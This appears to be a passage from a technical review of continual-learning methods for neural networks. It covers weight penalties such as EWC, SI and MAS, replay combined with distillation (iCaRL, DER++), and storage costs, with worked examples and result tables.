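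| | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 78.3 |
| LwF | 79.9 |
| Combined features of the models saved after each part | 80.6 |
| Joint training on all data so far, continued at each stage | 82.8 |

The combined features come from four saved models, so later training can't erase anything the earlier ones learned. LwF came within 0.7 points of this result with a single model, which suggests that it prevented most of the forgetting. Joint training was still more than 2 points better than the saved models. Hess and colleagues attribute the difference to features that a network learns only when trained on all the data together. LwF's teacher can't supply these features because it never learned them. Replay can restore some of this benefit, but it clearly exceeded the saved models, at 81.3%, only when the buffer held about 30% of the images from each earlier part.

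## Penalties on changing important weights

The other branch of regularisation constrains the network's weights, whereas LwF lets them change as long as the network's old outputs on new images stay the same. While the data for a task are still available, weight-based methods estimate how much the task depends on each weight. Later training includes a penalty for changing the important ones, and needs neither the old data nor a teacher.

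Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that on Permuted MNIST, penalising changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the second task. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), instead penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter more to the old task. It relies on many settings of a large network's weights performing equally well, so that a good solution for the new task probably lies near the old one.

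### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

EWC treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If tasks A and B have independent data $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B. The second is the log of the posterior after task A, which contains everything that task A's data imply about the weights. Large networks make the exact posterior impossible to compute, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. The log of a Gaussian is quadratic, and it has no linear term here because the slope is zero at the peak. Reversing the signs turns the search into minimising

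$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. A full Gaussian would also need a term for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so EWC keeps only one importance value $F_i$ per weight.

That value is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix:

$$F_i = \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

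Here $x$ is an old input, $y$ is a label drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities, and the derivative is taken at $\theta^*_A$. The value is high when a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot. Near a minimum, it approximates the second derivative of the loss but requires only first derivatives to compute.

EWC therefore stores two numbers per weight, its importance and its old value. The original method can keep a separate pair for each task. Online EWC keeps one running total of importance, in which older tasks gradually count for less.

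### A two-weight example

For example, a model might predict a number, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and assume normally distributed errors with a variance of 1. The Fisher information of each weight is then the average square of its input. The old task has inputs (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5) with correct outputs 2.5 and 1.5, which the weights (1, 1) fit exactly. These inputs give importances of 4 for $w_1$ and 0.25 for $w_2$.

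The new task has a single example, (1, 1), with a correct output of 4. The model currently predicts 2. With half the squared error as the loss and $\lambda = 1$, training ends as follows:

| | Final weights | New prediction (correct: 4) | Average old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | (2.00, 2.00) | 4.00 | 2.13 |
| Equal penalty of 2.125 on both weights | (1.48, 1.48) | 2.97 | 0.50 |
| EWC | (1.10, 2.52) | 3.62 | 0.31 |

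EWC moves the unimportant weight 16 times as far as the important one. It does better than the equal penalty on both tasks.

Dropping the pairwise terms made no difference in this example, because the products $x_1x_2$ cancel out over the two inputs. If both old inputs were (2, 0.5), the importances would not change. Lowering $w_1$ by 0.25 and raising $w_2$ by 1 would then leave the old predictions unchanged, but the penalty would still be 0.25.

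### First results and later replications

In the 2016 experiments, EWC learned a long sequence of Permuted MNIST tasks with only a modest rise in error. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on these tasks but slightly impairs new learning. The tasks all use the same ten digits as labels, so new classes never compete with old ones.

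Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 to 1, where 1 is human level or better. The agent learned several games with EWC, but its total score across the ten games stayed below 1 without it. Besides using EWC, the agent replayed recent experience from each game and had a few weights specific to each game.

### Estimating importance

EWC implementations compute the Fisher information in different ways. The definition requires a gradient for every possible label of every image. Many implementations use only the correct label, which gives the "empirical Fisher". Some also average the gradients over a batch before squaring them, which can hide a weight's importance. For example, squaring gradients of 3 and −3 and then averaging gives 9, but averaging them first gives 0.

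*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) reports 84.9% accuracy on task-incremental Split CIFAR-10 when the Fisher information is computed exactly, 83.3% when it is computed with the correct label only, and 69.5% with no penalty. Using 500 old images for the exact computation gave 84.6% and shortened total training by about a third. The best $\lambda$ can differ by orders of magnitude between ways of computing the Fisher information, so copying it from another paper may make EWC look worse than it is.

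Using only the correct label would also make the penalty disappear in the two-weight example, because the model fits the old data perfectly and its gradients on the correct outputs are zero. Confident classifiers come close to this. If a model gives the right class a probability of 0.99, the squared derivative for that class's score is 0.01², or 0.0001. Averaging over the model's own labels instead gives 0.0099, about a hundred times as much.

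In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) reverse the sign of every class score when they compute each weight's importance, so that confident, correct predictions produce large gradients. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal class-incremental tasks, this raised EWC's final accuracy from 10.6% to 29.4%.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, instead scales each example's contribution to the importance estimate so that it does not depend on how well the model fits that example. The scaling also limits the influence of wrong labels. In a small test with 5% of labels wrong, the mislabelled examples supplied 78% of the total importance under EWC and 5% after the correction. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the correction raised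 accuracy by 2.0 points. Liu and Chang's version does not always outperform ordinary EWC. In a separate comparison on ImageNet-R, it reached 56.9%, while ordinary EWC reached 59.8%.

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced synaptic intelligence (SI), which measures each weight's importance during training instead of in a separate pass afterwards. At each step, SI multiplies a weight's gradient by the weight's movement to estimate how much that movement changed the loss. It adds up the estimated reductions in loss and divides the total by the square of the weight's net movement, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Ignoring that constant, a weight that reduced the loss by 0.2 while moving 0.1 gets an importance of 20, and one that moved 1 for the same reduction gets 0.2. Noise in the gradients tends to inflate these importance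 values. They can also be negative, and the version in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) sets negative values to zero so that a new task can't weaken the protection of earlier ones.

Memory aware synapses (MAS; Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017) measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to each weight. It takes the gradient of the squared length of the output vector and averages its absolute value over many inputs. This needs no labels, so a network in a surveillance camera could update the importances from whatever the camera films and forget conditions it never meets. MAS also avoids a problem with SI, which tends to underrate useful weights in a pretrained network if they hardly move. However, Liu and Chang point out that a large negative class score contributes as much to the MAS measure as a large positive one. Making that score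 slightly less negative would barely affect the prediction, so MAS can protect weights that do not need it. MAS still reached 23.4% in their ten-task CIFAR-100 test, compared with 17.5% for online EWC and 9.9% for SI.

### Why the task number matters so much

A network trained with a weight penalty can retain everything it learned about old classes and still fail a class-incremental test because, as with LwF, no training example teaches it to give a bird a low "ship" score. The penalty can't correct this, since the output weights for "ship" had no role in the old task and are left free to change. The problem doesn't arise when the model receives the task number, because it then never compares the "bird" and "ship" scores.

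de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, identify a second problem. Each new image also pushes down the scores of old classes, by an amount that depends on the image. The gradient of a weight penalty depends only on the current weights, so it can offset the average push but not the different push from each image. The researchers checked this on a network small enough to compute the full Fisher matrix, including all pairs of weights. Even with this matrix, the class-incremental loss fell at first and then rose again.

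Their main tests compared three weight penalties with DER++, a replay method that also uses distillation, holding 200 examples. All methods made 20 passes over each task. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| | Split MNIST, task given | Split MNIST, not given | Split CIFAR-10, task given | Split CIFAR-10, not given | Split Tiny-ImageNet, task given | Split Tiny-ImageNet, not given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
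| Fine-tuning | 98.1 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 19.6 | 28.0 | 3.8 |
| EWC | 97.2 | 19.8 | 95.5 | 20.9 | 34.2 | 4.6 |
| Online EWC | 99.2 | 20.2 | 95.9 | 21.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 |
| SI | 97.5 | 19.7 | 92.6 | 19.8 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| EFC | 98.3 | 51.4 | 96.2 | 50.2 | 37.2 | 8.8 |
| DER++, 200 examples | 98.6 | 71.1 | 95.4 | 62.3 | 39.0 | 10.5 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 82.0 | 60.0 |

Without the task number, the penalties scored about 20% on the first two benchmarks, which is what a model gets by recognising only the last two of ten classes. With the task number, they clearly helped only on Tiny-ImageNet. Fine-tuning already scored close to joint training on the other two, partly because the CIFAR-10 network used frozen, pretrained features. Van de Ven's network learned its features from scratch, so there was more forgetting for EWC to prevent.

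EFC, the researchers' own method, turns the EWC penalty into a signal that acts on the network's neurons and varies with each input image. This greatly improved class-incremental accuracy without stored examples, though DER++ still did better. EFC has to run the network repeatedly until its activity settles before each update, which makes it hard to use on large networks.

Better estimates of which weights are important can evidently prevent a lot of damage in class-incremental learning. Liu and Chang's version gained 19 points on CIFAR-100. In an image segmentation test where five new object classes followed fifteen old ones, Wiest's correction raised the score from 9.5% with EWC to 46.8%. De Haan and colleagues' conclusion that weight penalties fail however good the estimates are is therefore too strong. But better estimates don't supply the missing comparisons between old and new classes,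 and Liu and Chang's version fell to 18.0% when CIFAR-100 was split into twenty tasks.

### Exploding gradients in online training

EWC needs a separate pass over each finished task, which is impossible in the online setting. A variant called EWC++ instead updates a moving average of the Fisher information with each batch. In the 2021 online class-incremental tests by Mai and colleagues, EWC++ performed almost the same as fine-tuning. Both reached 3.7% accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, and on Split MiniImageNet EWC++ reached 3.5% and fine-tuning 3.4%.

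Mai and colleagues blame exploding gradients. The penalty's gradient for one weight is $\lambda F_i(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)$. Preventing forgetting requires a large $\lambda$, and learning new classes moves some weights far from their old values, so these gradients become enormous. Under the penalty alone, one step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies a weight's distance from its old value by $1 - \eta\lambda F_i$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda F_i = 30$, the factor is −2, so each step moves the weight to the other side of its old value and doubles the distance. A distance of 0.01 grows to about 10 in ten steps.

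The researchers suggest a penalty whose gradient stops growing at large distances. This could make training stable, but it probably wouldn't solve the class-incremental problem, since de Haan and colleagues tuned each method over many passes in their 2026 tests and still found little benefit. EWC also gained little in Mai and colleagues' online domain-incremental tests, where no new classes appear. It beat fine-tuning by 1.4 points on images with increasing noise and was 2.4 points worse on CORe50.

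### Keeping old skills at the expense of new ones

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, tested EWC on a robot-control model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces movements. The model started with a 59.8% success rate over ten simulated tasks. The researchers collected new demonstrations for five tasks on which it did poorly, starting from moments when it was uncertain, and then trained it further. These were the success rates in per cent:

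| | All ten tasks | Five targeted tasks | Five other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only, standard learning rate | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |
| New data only, very low learning rate | 62.8 | 34.4 | 91.2 |
| New data only, EWC and very low learning rate | 61.4 | 32.0 | 90.8 |
| New data with replay of all old data | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |

EWC kept most of the old skills but limited improvement on the targeted tasks. It did no better than the low learning rate alone, so the table gives no evidence that weighting by importance helped. Replay drew on the entire original training set, and a small buffer might not do as well.

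### When old data cannot be kept

Weight penalties are most useful when privacy rules or missing records make replay impossible. LwF also works without old data, but it depends on new images resembling old ones. A weight penalty is based on each weight's importance for the old data, so it can protect features that the new images don't activate. It also doesn't require an extra pass through an old model for each new image.

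Liu and Chang compared the two approaches on CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and five in each of the ten that followed. Accuracy averaged over the sequence was 27.0% for EWC, 27.4% for the class-incremental version of LwF and 60.9% for their corrected EWC. The corrected version also beat iCaRL, which stored 20 images per old class and reached 54.2%. Starting with half the classes favours methods that protect the first task well, so this lead may not hold when tasks are of equal size.

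Penalties also suit problems where the model doesn't have to tell classes apart. In Wiest's tests, ordinary EWC reduced the final error of a diffusion model on MNIST from 0.068 to 0.030, and the final error of a model forecasting weather, electricity use and traffic from 0.273 to 0.239. Saving memory is a weaker reason to choose penalties, because storing two extra numbers per weight can take more memory than a small image buffer.

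## Combining stored examples with distillation

Replay and distillation provide different information about old classes. A replay buffer holds real images of them, which LwF does not store. In distillation, the teacher model provides soft targets, which spread probability over several classes, while the labels in ordinary replay only name the correct one. Most distillation-based methods now keep a replay buffer as well, according to *Pushing the Limits of Distillation-Based Continual Learning via Classifier-Proximal Lightweight Plugins* (2025).

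Even one stored image can reveal a change that LwF misses. In the small network from the LwF section, the score for an old image of a bird fell from 0.5 to −0.25, but distillation on new images did not detect the drop. If the buffer had held that image and its old score, the loss would have included the squared difference of 0.56, and training would have pushed the score back up.

*Essentials for Class Incremental Learning* (2021) proposes a test of how much a model's scores reveal about similarities between classes. The test uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups. It removes the model's highest score for each image and checks whether the remaining scores still identify the right group.

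### One loss for both families

Let $B$ be a batch of new images and $M$ a batch of replayed ones. Write $\ell$ for the classification loss against the labels, and $D$ for a distillation loss that compares the model's outputs with those of an earlier version. A general loss is then

$$L = \ell(B) + b\,\ell(M) + c\,D(B) + d\,D(M).$$

The weights $b$, $c$ and $d$ determine the method:

| Method | New labels | Old labels | Distillation on new images | Distillation on old images | Source of soft targets |
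|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| MIR | yes | yes, for the most harmed images | – | – | – |
| LwF | yes | – | yes | – | Model from the last task boundary |
| iCaRL | yes | partly | yes | yes | Model from the last task boundary |
| ER+LwF | yes | yes | yes | yes | Model from the last task boundary |
| DER++ | yes | yes | – | yes | Scores saved with each image |

MIR only changes which images are in $M$, so it can be combined with any of the distillation terms.

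Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, propose a similar objective that also covers weight penalties. It adds two terms to the loss on the new task, one for changes in outputs and one for changes in weights. ER fits because a label is a soft target with all its probability on one class. EWC uses only the weight term. (For ER, the paper puts the model's output and the label in the wrong order in the KL divergence, which would make it infinite.)

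### iCaRL

iCaRL, the 2016 method for which LwF.MC served as a baseline, combines replay and distillation with a different classifier. It divides a fixed number of slots equally among the classes seen so far. With 2,000 slots, each class has 200 images when there are ten classes and 20 when there are a hundred.

iCaRL chooses images whose average features are close to the average for the whole class. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the features of image $x$ and $\mu$ their average over all the training images $X$ of the class. The $k$th choice is

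$$p_k = \arg\min_{x\in X}\Big\|\mu-\frac1k\Big(\varphi(x)+\sum_{j<k}\varphi(p_j)\Big)\Big\|.$$

iCaRL chooses which images to store by herding, which picks images one at a time to keep their average close to the average of the whole class. For example, if four images have values of 0, 1, 2 and 5 on a single feature, the average is 2, and herding picks 2 first, then 1, then 5. When new classes need space, iCaRL deletes the images picked last from each class, so the remaining images still approximate the average well. Herding needs all the images of a class at once, so Mai and colleagues replaced it with reservoir sampling in their online tests.

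When new classes arrive, iCaRL records the old model's outputs on both the new and the stored images, then trains on all the images. For a stored image of a bird, the target for "ship" is 0, which provides the comparison that LwF.MC lacks. The target for "bird" is the old model's output instead of the true label, so the entry in the table is "partly".

At test time, iCaRL assigns an image to the class whose stored images have average features closest to that image's features, rather than using the output layer. It recomputes these averages with the current network, so they stay up to date as the features change.

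The *iCaRL* experiments removed these components in turn on CIFAR-100, with 2,000 stored images. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the sequence:

| Classes added at a time | Full iCaRL | Without distillation | With ordinary output layer | With ordinary output layer, without distillation | LwF.MC (no stored images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 57.6 | 36.6 | 57.0 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 64.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 | 58.1 | 44.4 |
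| 50 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 61.5 | 64.5 |

Stored images mattered most when there were many small updates. With only two groups of 50 classes, LwF.MC did better than replay with an ordinary output layer and no distillation.

Distillation helped when classes arrived in large groups, but with two classes at a time it cut the accuracy of the ordinary output layer from 57.0% to 36.6%. This is probably because iCaRL trains the old-class scores only on the previous model's outputs, so errors could build up over 49 updates. The features were still good, since the same network reached 57.0% with the nearest-average classifier.

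Several later methods kept iCaRL's replay and distillation but corrected the output layer instead of replacing it. *How Efficient Are Today's Continual Learning Algorithms?* (2023) describes three of them. End-to-End fine-tunes the layer on a balanced set of images, BiC rescales the scores of new classes using a validation set, and WA scales the new classes' weights to match the size of the old ones.

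### Frozen teachers and saved scores

ER+LwF adds LwF's distillation loss to experience replay. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from the last task boundary, can provide targets for any image, including new ones. But the method has to know when a task ends so it can replace the copy. As in LwF, each new teacher can also pass on errors from the one before.

Dark Experience Replay (DER), which Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, needs neither task boundaries nor a saved model. When reservoir sampling admits an image to the buffer, DER also stores the scores $z$ that the model gives it at that moment, before the softmax. Later training keeps the model's scores $h(x)$ close to the stored ones. DER++ also uses the label, with the loss

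$$L = \ell(B) + \alpha\,\|h(x')-z'\|^2 + \beta\,\ell(x'',y''),$$

where $x'$ and $x''$ come from two separate random draws from the buffer, and the last two terms are averages over those draws. Buzzega and colleagues found that setting both weights to 0.5 gave stable results, and *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) still uses these values.

With saved scores, the target for a stored bird photo never changes, so later models' errors can't affect it. However, the scores may come from a model that had barely learned the class. If the buffer stores a ship photo just after the stream switches from birds and dogs to ships and guitars, the model may still give "dog" the highest score. DER++ also trains on the photo's label to correct such cases.

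The saved scores also lack anything the model learned later, such as how a bird resembles an aeroplane. X-DER, a successor to DER++, adds this information to the stored scores, and it outperformed DER++ in seven of the eight comparisons in *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022). Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues noted a practical drawback of DER++ in 2023: its usual implementation fixes the number of output classes in advance, because it replays scores for classes that had not yet appeared.

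In the class-incremental tests of 2020, with 50 passes per task on CIFAR-10 and 100 on Tiny ImageNet, the final accuracies in per cent were:

| Stored images | CIFAR-10, 200 | CIFAR-10, 500 | CIFAR-10, 5,120 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 | Tiny ImageNet, 500 | Tiny ImageNet, 5,120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 44.8 | 57.7 | 82.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 27.4 |
| iCaRL | 49.0 | 47.6 | 55.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 14.1 |
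| FDR | 30.9 | 28.7 | 19.7 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 29.0 |
| DER | 61.9 | 70.5 | 83.8 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 36.7 |
| DER++ | 64.9 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 19.4 | 39.0 |

On CIFAR-10, DER++ led ER by 20 points with a buffer of 200 images but by less than 3 with 5,120. Soft targets seem to matter less when the buffer holds hundreds of labelled examples per class. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, even the largest buffer held about 26 images per class, and DER++ led by nearly 12 points.

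FDR also matches old outputs on stored images but saves those outputs at task boundaries. Buzzega and colleagues take its lower accuracy as evidence that saving outputs throughout training does no harm and may help. Timing is probably not the whole explanation, since FDR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to the level of fine-tuning as the buffer grew.

Two further experiments support the case for saved scores. When the researchers trained new networks on the buffers alone, DER's buffer gave higher accuracy than ER's, especially when the buffers were small. They also built a stream of handwritten digits that rotate gradually while the classes change, so there are no clear tasks. With 500 stored images, DER++ reached 69.6% accuracy on this stream and ER reached 65.0%.

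DER++ has done less well in online tests. In 2023, Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues found that on Split CIFAR-100 it scored 0.5 points below ER with 500 stored images and about 1 point above it with 2,000 or 8,000. ER+LwF scored 4.0, 2.2 and 1.8 points above ER at the three sizes, and also scored higher than MIR. DER++ may do less well online because its saved scores are less useful when the model has seen each new batch only briefly before saving them.

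Recent evidence suggests that using an earlier version of the model as a teacher matters more than which version is used. In *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), the average score was 0.584 without distillation and 0.703 with the latest saved model as teacher. It was 0.715 when the teacher for each batch was either a randomly chosen saved model or the one with the lowest loss on that batch. The original model, from before any of the tasks, was a weaker teacher, at 0.659.

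The teacher can also change gradually. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) uses a moving average of the student's weights as the teacher, because a frozen teacher fell behind and using the student itself made training unstable. Distillation for language models can also use answers the student generates, as in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

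### When distillation outweighs new learning

Adding distillation to replay can reduce accuracy if its weight is too large. In 2021, Mai and colleagues tested the loss

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{labels}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{distillation}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\text{number of new classes}}{\text{number of old and new classes}},$$

applying both terms to new and replayed images. This is the weighting from BiC, which *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) also describes. The idea is that a model with more old classes has more to preserve. But in the last task of Split CIFAR-100, with five new classes and 95 old ones, $\lambda$ is only 0.05, and distillation has 19 times the weight of the labels.

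To see the effect, suppose the labels pull a weight towards 1 and distillation pulls it towards 0, each with a squared penalty. The total is lowest when the weight equals $\lambda$, so it moves only 5% of the way towards the value that suits the labels. Mai and colleagues found that accuracy on new classes was almost zero near the end of training. They suggested using the square root of the ratio instead, which raises $\lambda$ in the last task to 0.22. The final accuracies, in per cent, were:

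| | 1,000 stored images | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 7.6 | 17.0 | 18.4 |
| ER, standard distillation weight | 11.7 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| ER, square-root weight | 12.6 | 21.2 | 24.2 |
| MIR | 7.6 | 18.2 | 19.3 |
| MIR, standard distillation weight | 12.0 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| MIR, square-root weight | 12.4 | 20.7 | 23.2 |

With the standard weight, a buffer ten times as large made no difference. The small $\lambda$ also applies to the labels of replayed images, so the model could learn little from the extra examples. This weight still helped with 1,000 images, probably because recency bias was so severe without distillation. With the square-root weight, MIR no longer outperformed ER.

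### A regulariser without a teacher

Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Forget Less, Retain More*, add a regulariser to replay that uses neither a teacher nor saved scores. Let $p_k(x)$ be the model's probability for class $k$ on one of $n$ new images, and $\bar p_k$ its average over those images. Their information-maximisation (IM) term is

$$R_{\text{IM}} = -\frac1n\sum_x\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)\;+\;\sum_k \bar p_k\log \bar p_k.$$

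The first part is low when each prediction is confident, and the second is low when the predictions are spread over many classes. With two images and two classes, $R_{\text{IM}}$ is 0 if the model gives the two classes equal probability for each image, or if it confidently assigns both images to the same class. If it confidently assigns them to different classes, $R_{\text{IM}}$ falls to −0.69.

The second part rewards spreading predictions over old classes too, even though the new images contain only new classes. This probably helps by counteracting recency bias. Consistent with this, rewarding confidence alone did not generally help in the tests. With ER and 500 stored images on Split CIFAR-100, applying IM to the new images gave 33.6% accuracy, compared with 21.7% from applying it to the replayed images.

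They added IM to five replay methods, including STAR, which adds small weight perturbations to ER, and Refresh Learning, a method from Wang and colleagues that briefly unlearns the current data and then relearns it, here on top of DER++. Both datasets had ten tasks. Each cell gives accuracy without and with IM, in per cent:

| Stored images | CIFAR-100, 500 | CIFAR-100, 1,000 | CIFAR-100, 2,000 | Tiny ImageNet, 1,000 | Tiny ImageNet, 2,000 | Tiny ImageNet, 4,000 |
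|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 21.6 → 33.6 | 29.6 → 39.8 | 36.3 → 46.2 | 13.3 → 21.6 | 18.0 → 27.0 | 25.2 → 32.1 |
| DER | 33.6 → 40.6 | 42.6 → 48.7 | 51.9 → 53.6 | 23.3 → 28.1 | 31.4 → 33.3 | 35.7 → 38.7 |
| DER++ | 40.4 → 41.6 | 45.9 → 47.3 | 52.5 → 54.3 | 23.0 → 27.5 | 31.2 → 33.3 | 38.0 → 38.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 40.8 → 42.7 | 48.0 → 49.5 | 53.6 → 55.1 | 18.5 → 25.5 | 21.8 → 30.1 | 33.6 → 35.2 |
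| STAR | 28.6 → 34.7 | 36.9 → 43.4 | 46.6 → 48.8 | 16.8 → 25.8 | 23.2 → 26.1 | 26.3 → 34.7 |

IM raised accuracy in all 30 comparisons. On CIFAR-100, it added 10 to 12 points to ER but less than 2 to DER++, so IM and distillation may correct some of the same errors. Saved scores helped more than IM, since DER++ without IM beat ER with IM at every buffer size. With a 500-image buffer on CIFAR-100, IM also reduced forgetting from 73.8 to 47.9 points for ER and from 50.7 to 46.0 for DER++.

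Adding IM to a version of iCaRL also improved accuracy on UCF101, a video dataset of human actions, from 68.4% to 75.6% with five stored videos per class and from 81.1% to 83.5% with 20.

Weight penalties combined less well with replay. On CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, Alssum and colleagues found that EWC raised ER's accuracy from 21.6% to 24.2% but cut that of DER++ from 40.4% to 18.0%. The cause may be that they gave every regulariser the same weight of 0.5.

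## Storage and computing costs

Replay buffers, distillation teachers and importance values all take up memory, but studies seldom measure them in the same units. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *LibContinual* that researchers often compare methods on accuracy alone and treat memory as a loose constraint.

### One scale of bytes

An uncompressed colour image takes three bytes per pixel, so a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 bytes. Storing 1,000 of these images takes 3.1 MB, and storing 10,000 takes 31 MB. A CORe50 image of 128 by 128 pixels takes 49 KB, and 10,000 take 492 MB.

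Each weight of a network usually takes four bytes. LwF's teacher is as large as the model, and EWC's old weights and importances together take twice as much space. The table converts these into images, using the weight counts that Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *Layers Matter*, give for three common networks:

| | Size (MB) | Same space in CIFAR images | In CORe50 images | In ImageNet images (224 × 224) |
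|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF teacher, ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) | 45 | 14,600 | 910 | 300 |
| EWC, ResNet-18 | 90 | 29,200 | 1,820 | 600 |
| LwF teacher, ResNet-50 (23.7 million) | 95 | 30,900 | 1,930 | 630 |
| EWC, ResNet-50 | 190 | 61,700 | 3,860 | 1,260 |
| LwF teacher, ViT-B/16 (85.7 million) | 343 | 111,600 | 6,970 | 2,280 |
| EWC, ViT-B/16 | 686 | 223,200 | 13,900 | 4,550 |

Replay needs less storage than regularisation when images are small and the network is large. The values EWC stores for a ResNet-50 take 190 MB, while the entire CIFAR-100 training set takes 154 MB. Replay needs more storage when images are large. *No Forgetting Learning* (2025) reports that a buffer of 20,000 ImageNet images takes 3,011 MB, which is 67 times the size of a ResNet-18 teacher.

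Text takes even less space. A passage of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 2 KB at four bytes per token. A frozen copy of a language model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, as much as 8 million such passages.

Some replay methods store a little extra data with each image. DER++ saves a score for every class, which adds 400 bytes per image when there are 100 classes, or 13% of the size of a CIFAR image. Compressed buffers fit more images into the same space.

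#### How long the memory is in use

The replay buffer and EWC's values must be kept between tasks. LwF stores nothing extra between tasks, because it copies the current model to use as the teacher when a new task starts and can delete that copy when the task ends. The finished model runs without a teacher. In addition to its buffer, MIR temporarily needs memory at each training step for either a second copy of the weights or the information required to undo the virtual update.

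LwF does not need the teacher (the old model) during training if it records the teacher's responses to the new images beforehand, as in Li and Hoiem's original procedure. The last of 20 Split CIFAR-100 tasks has 2,500 new images and 95 old classes, so the recorded probabilities take up 0.95 MB, compared with 45 MB for the teacher.

Recording the teacher's responses works only if the model sees the same images every time. Random shifts and colour changes produce a new version of the image at each pass, and each version needs its own response from the teacher. Oren and Wolf's best LwF results in 2021 depended on such changes, so giving them up to save 44 MB might not be worthwhile. Recording also fails in the online setting, where most of a task's images arrive after the model has started to change.

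### Replay against EWC at equal storage

Moser and colleagues argue that EWC should protect some layers of a network more strongly than others. Their version divides the penalty by a fixed factor from each layer to the next. In an appendix, they compare both forms of EWC with experience replay (ER) on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. These are average accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

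| | MediumCNN | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, 500 stored images | 44.1 | 65.8 | 62.0 |
| ER, 2,000 | 44.3 | 72.5 | 68.4 |
| ER, 6,200 | 49.3 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| EWC, same penalty strength in all layers | 57.2 | 55.5 | 45.3 |
| EWC, strength varying by layer | 59.8 | 54.2 | 43.1 |
| ER with 500 images plus layer-varying EWC | 57.4 | 59.3 | 50.5 |

The researchers chose 6,200 images, or 19 MB, to match EWC's storage on MediumCNN, a small network that they trained from scratch. Ordinary EWC beat replay there by about 8 points. In the ResNet comparisons, EWC had the advantage of more storage. On ResNet-18, ordinary EWC used 90 MB, but replay with 500 images (1.5 MB) beat it by 10 points.

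The size of the buffer doesn't seem to explain why replay did badly on MediumCNN, since increasing it from 500 to 2,000 images made almost no difference. Computation doesn't explain it either, because ER trained on as many replayed images as new ones, so each of its steps took about twice as much computation as a step on new images alone.

In Moser and colleagues' experiments, combining ER and EWC scored between ER with 500 images and layer-varying EWC on all three networks, so using only the better of the two would have given higher accuracy. Their conclusion that the methods work well together is therefore generous, although the combination did beat ER alone on MediumCNN at every buffer size. EWC's penalty may have been too strong once replay was also protecting the old tasks. Alssum and colleagues saw something similar in 2025, when adding EWC to DER++ more than halved its accuracy.

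EWC's 57.2% is also far above the 10.6% it reached in Liu and Chang's class-incremental test, almost certainly because the model here received the task number.

Extra storage may improve accuracy very little when the network starts out well trained. For a ViT-B/16 pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, *Layers Matter* reports class-incremental CIFAR-100 accuracies of 88.9% for fine-tuning, 89.3% for EWC and 88.0% for LwF. EWC used 686 MB of extra storage to gain 0.4 points over fine-tuning.

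Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2025, counting everything a method stores beyond the network. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's final accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. However, 100 MB holds about 32,500 images, or 65% of the training set, so replaying them is close to retraining on everything. EWC and LwF used little memory and had low accuracy.

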